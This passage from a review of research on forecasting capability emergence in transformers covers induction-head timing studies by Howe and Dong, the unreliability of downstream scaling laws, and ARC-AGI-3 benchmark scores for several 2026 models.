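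In another experiment, they trained 60 models on artificial text to find out when induction heads form. They varied how often an earlier token recurs and how reliably the same token follows it again, then fitted a boundary between the conditions where the heads form and those where they don't. If an earlier token recurs at 10 per cent of positions, the boundary is at about 37 per cent reliability. If it recurs at only 1 per cent of positions, the boundary rises to 89 per cent. A Bayesian learner with unlimited data would eventually learn induction on either side of this boundary. The models' failure to form induction heads must therefore come from limited training, or from something about the network that the posterior omits.

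This is the most thoroughly vetted of the three timing studies. The machine learning conference ICML accepted it as a poster for 2026, and its three authors work at Georgetown University. The other two are single-author preprints.

### Dating induction from the copy head

Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts that induction appears at the same time in every seed. To forecast the differences between seeds, Howe tracked the copy head, the part of the induction circuit that forms first. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings on an artificial language with repeated passages, and counted induction as present once repetition lowered the loss by at least 2 nats at two measurements in a row. The models met this criterion between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

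An alarm went off when the copy head's attention score reached 0.10. Induction appeared 825 to 1,125 steps later, with a median of 975 steps, or about 15 per cent of the wait for induction. The rank correlation between when the alarm went off and when induction appeared was 0.977. A threshold on the training loss gave the same correlation but only 50 steps of warning, because it detected the change as it happened. Howe therefore reports the warning time alongside the correlation.

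Howe then used 15 of the runs to set a forecast interval 300 steps wide, and all of the other 15 arrivals fell inside it. A forecast that gave every seed the same arrival step would have needed an interval 1,750 steps wide to cover all 30 runs, so the copy head helps predict when the arrival will occur in each run.

An alarm that always goes off would never miss an arrival, so Howe also trained networks that could not learn induction. Some saw text without repetition, and others had only one layer. For the later tests, Howe published the rule and the pass mark before training the new networks:

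| New condition | Arrivals inside the interval | False alarms in networks that could not learn induction |
|---|---|---|
| Wider network, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Language in which the copy head is useful by itself | No interval tested | 10 of 10 for the copy head alone, 0 of 10 for a combined signal |
| New learning rate | 5 of 5, with a wider interval | None |

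The third condition was designed to make the rule fail. In its language, the next token depends partly on the token before the current one, so a copy head lowers the loss even if induction never follows. The combined signal requires both a copy head and a small improvement on repeated text at the same measurement. Howe had specified this signal in advance, and it gave a median warning of 1,900 steps. Across all the experiments, it raised no false alarms in 33 networks that could not learn induction, though with that sample size the true rate could still be as high as about 9 per cent.

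The gap between the alarm and induction, which the first rule fixed at 975 steps, changed with the optimizer's settings. Halving the learning rate made it 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Howe replaced the fixed gap with a ratio. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at about 84 per cent of the time to induction, so the new rule predicts induction at 1.19 times the step of the alarm, with an interval from 1.11 to 1.36.

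This interval is much easier to hit. For an alarm at step 5,500, it runs from about step 6,100 to step 7,480, a range nearly as wide as the spread of arrivals among the first 30 seeds. The five successes at a new learning rate are therefore weaker evidence than the earlier ones. The observed ratios were all between 1.16 and 1.23, so a narrower interval would also have contained them, but Howe had not registered one.

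The rule is an empirical regularity and does not involve a prior or posterior. The learning-rate result is evidence against an exact Bayesian account of the timing, because changing the learning rate leaves the data and the prior unchanged. The batch-size result is closer to Bayesian expectations. When the batch size was halved, the gap in Howe's small networks lasted 2.35 times as many steps but only about 18 per cent more examples. By contrast, the language models of Aoyama and colleagues used fewer tokens when the batch was smaller.

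In public language models, the copy head also develops before induction. At Pythia's last checkpoint before induction, the copy head's score was already 0.37, about ten times its starting level. Howe also found the same order in two generations of OLMo, another family of public models. However, these checkpoints can't confirm the forecasts for individual seeds, because all five Pythia models acquired induction between the same two checkpoints.

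Howe also reports failed predictions. Howe had expected the copy head to form even without repetition in the text, but it did not. In separate experiments on grokking, where a network starts to generalize long after it has fitted its training examples, one signal seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. It failed on fresh runs because it had mostly been detecting the experimenter's interventions. Publishing such failures makes the successes more credible. However, the registrations are in Howe's own code repository, not an independent registry, and the paper reports no replication by anyone else. A replication would be cheap because the experiments ran on a single consumer graphics card.

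### A constant ratio between two dates

Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, arrives at a similar rule from a theory of how circuits form. Dong, an independent researcher, compares a circuit to a crystal that starts to grow only when several parts happen to line up at once. If every extra part multiplies the average wait by the same factor e^β, then for a circuit with K parts

arrival of the circuit / arrival of its first part = e^(β(K−1)).

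An induction head has two parts, so the ratio is e^β. The theory gives the form of the rule but not the value of β. Dong fitted the ratio on five Pythia models, got 1.241, and used that value unchanged to predict when induction would appear in six others. Five of these were versions trained on text with duplicates removed, and the sixth had a billion weights, more than any model in the fit. All six predictions were within 25 per cent of when induction actually appeared, the margin Dong had set in advance, and the median error was 5 per cent.

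That is less impressive than it sounds, because Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000. Dong dates each part by when its score crosses 0.5, interpolating between checkpoints. With Howe's scores, this method puts induction near step 730. Dividing by 1.241 puts the copy head near step 590, in the same gap. Dating the copy head this way therefore requires the checkpoint at step 1,000, and by then induction has already formed.

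Dong also made forecasts from a single attention score at step 512, when induction was still absent. All six were again within the margin, with a median error of 12.8 per cent. These forecasts are a better test of what someone could have known in advance. As a control, Dong made the forecast from 200 random attention heads, which gave an error of 42.5 per cent. A stricter baseline would be to predict the same step for every Pythia model. Since these models all share a batch size and context size, the formula of Aoyama and colleagues implies that this baseline should also do well.

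OLMo-1B gave a ratio of 1.244, almost exactly the frozen value, but its public checkpoints are about 4 billion tokens apart, too far apart to measure the ratio to within a fraction of a per cent. The ratio of 1.19 in Howe's artificial-language networks is a better sign, although Howe used different thresholds.

The forecasts also seem too accurate for the assumptions behind them. Dong assumes that the wait for a circuit is memoryless, meaning that the chance of completing it in the next step does not depend on how long the wait has already lasted. Only about 19 per cent of memoryless waits fall within 25 per cent of their average, so six successes in six would be very unlikely. Dong suggests that some runs go through all their stages faster than others, which would keep the ratio stable. This is plausible, and small networks trained from scratch did show this pattern. But in that case, Dong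 observed the stable ratio rather than deriving it from the theory.

Dong presents the theory as a rival to Bayesian ones, arguing that a posterior shows which solution the data favour, but not how quickly training reaches it. One of Dong's experiments gives this argument some support. It continued training a Pythia model with 70 million weights on ordinary text mixed with repeated passages. Induction formed in none of 12 runs when repeated passages made up 26 per cent of the mix or less, and in four of five runs at 28 per cent. At 20 per cent, making the batch eight times larger did not help. By the log-odds formula, going from 26 to 28 per cent should shorten the wait by about 7 per cent, rather than determine whether induction forms. However, the runs had a fixed length, and Dong expects that induction would appear and disappear in much longer runs below the threshold.

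The derivation depends on an unproved assumption about how thoroughly training explores the weights before a circuit forms. Dong also withdrew one set of measurements after finding that the networks had solved the task by a shortcut. One frozen prediction failed, as Dong reports. Until someone else repeats the work, the frozen ratio is a promising regularity in one family of models, and the theory behind it is much less certain.

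### Why the copy head can surprise and induction need not

These forecasts are compatible with both Lavie and colleagues' argument that the jump to copying in softmax attention comes without warning and Baherwani and colleagues' finding that capabilities arrive at random times. Dong, however, presents the forecasts as a direct counterexample to both claims.

Lavie and colleagues' claim is about the copy head. Howe and Dong use the copy head to predict when induction will appear, so their rules work only after that head has begun to form. In Howe's runs, the alarm came after 84 per cent of the wait for induction, and nothing forecast the copy head itself. The formula of Aoyama and colleagues covers some of this earlier period because it needs only the training settings, but it gives the same prediction for every seed.

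Forecasts are also possible when arrival times are random. The starting weights may affect when a capability appears in a way that nobody can predict before training, but the copy head's progress can still be measured during the run. The studies also timed different events. Baherwani and colleagues timed the first correct answer to one particular prompt, while Aoyama and colleagues timed the start of a change in attention. That difference could also explain why larger models were earlier in Baherwani and colleagues' study, while model size did not matter in Aoyama and colleagues' study.

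Induction is also an unusually favourable case for forecasting, because researchers already know its parts and the order in which they form. Dong tested the same family of models on a harder task, inferring labels from examples in the prompt. The models with 410 million and 1 billion weights learned it after about 3,900 steps, the model with 160 million weights learned it after about 12,400, and the model with 70 million never learned it. Nobody could have predicted these differences from when induction appeared, which hardly varied with model size.

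For most abilities, nobody knows which part forms first. Howe names this as the main obstacle to forecasts for the largest models. A second obstacle is that a company usually trains such a model only once, so it has no runs with different seeds for setting an interval and no runs in which the ability cannot form.

### Benchmarks and released models

Developers often try to forecast a benchmark score instead of a circuit. They train a series of small models, plot the score against the training loss, and extend the curve to a larger model. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to check how often this works. Only 18, or 39 per cent, improved along a predictable curve. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy to extrapolate.

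The pattern for a given task also depended on the study's set-up. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, changed direction in one study but followed a smooth curve in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend because its models' losses were too similar, but a trend appeared in a set-up with a wider range of models.

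The 39 per cent figure is therefore not a general rate of predictability. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that their data come from only two earlier projects and that better methods might make more tasks predictable. Their curves also compare finished models and checkpoints by loss, so a jump in a curve does not directly show when a change happens within a training run. Still, the result is a reason for caution about extending a forecast from induction to abilities in general. Even the smooth curves are empirical regularities that nobody derived from a prior.

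Such curves work best when the training data stay the same. According to work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, described in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), pretraining loss is then a good guide to ability even if the model's size, architecture or training settings change. Successive commercial models are rarely trained on the same data.

The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles. It reports that the best score of any leading model at the benchmark's release in March 2026 was 0.50 per cent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the foundation's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles. On a graph with only these two points, the rise looks like the sudden change that theories of staged learning try to explain.

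But the two scores belong to different models from different companies, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the training data, training methods and scale all changed. A third model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, had scored 30.16 per cent in July, so whether the graph appears to show a single jump depends on which models it includes. The score also depends on the harness. On the day GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, it scored 99.9 per cent on another harness with features that OpenAI had designed for managing long contexts.

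A Bayesian theory makes no definite prediction here, because nobody can list the hypotheses that such a model might form about unfamiliar puzzles, and models from different companies don't share a single N. The rise therefore can't confirm the theory, and a slow rise would not have refuted it. Nor does the rise test theories based on gradient dynamics, which describe how one set of weights changes during training. A company could run a real test on its own checkpoints by publishing, early in a training run, a forecast for one ability and the rule for deciding when the model has acquired it.
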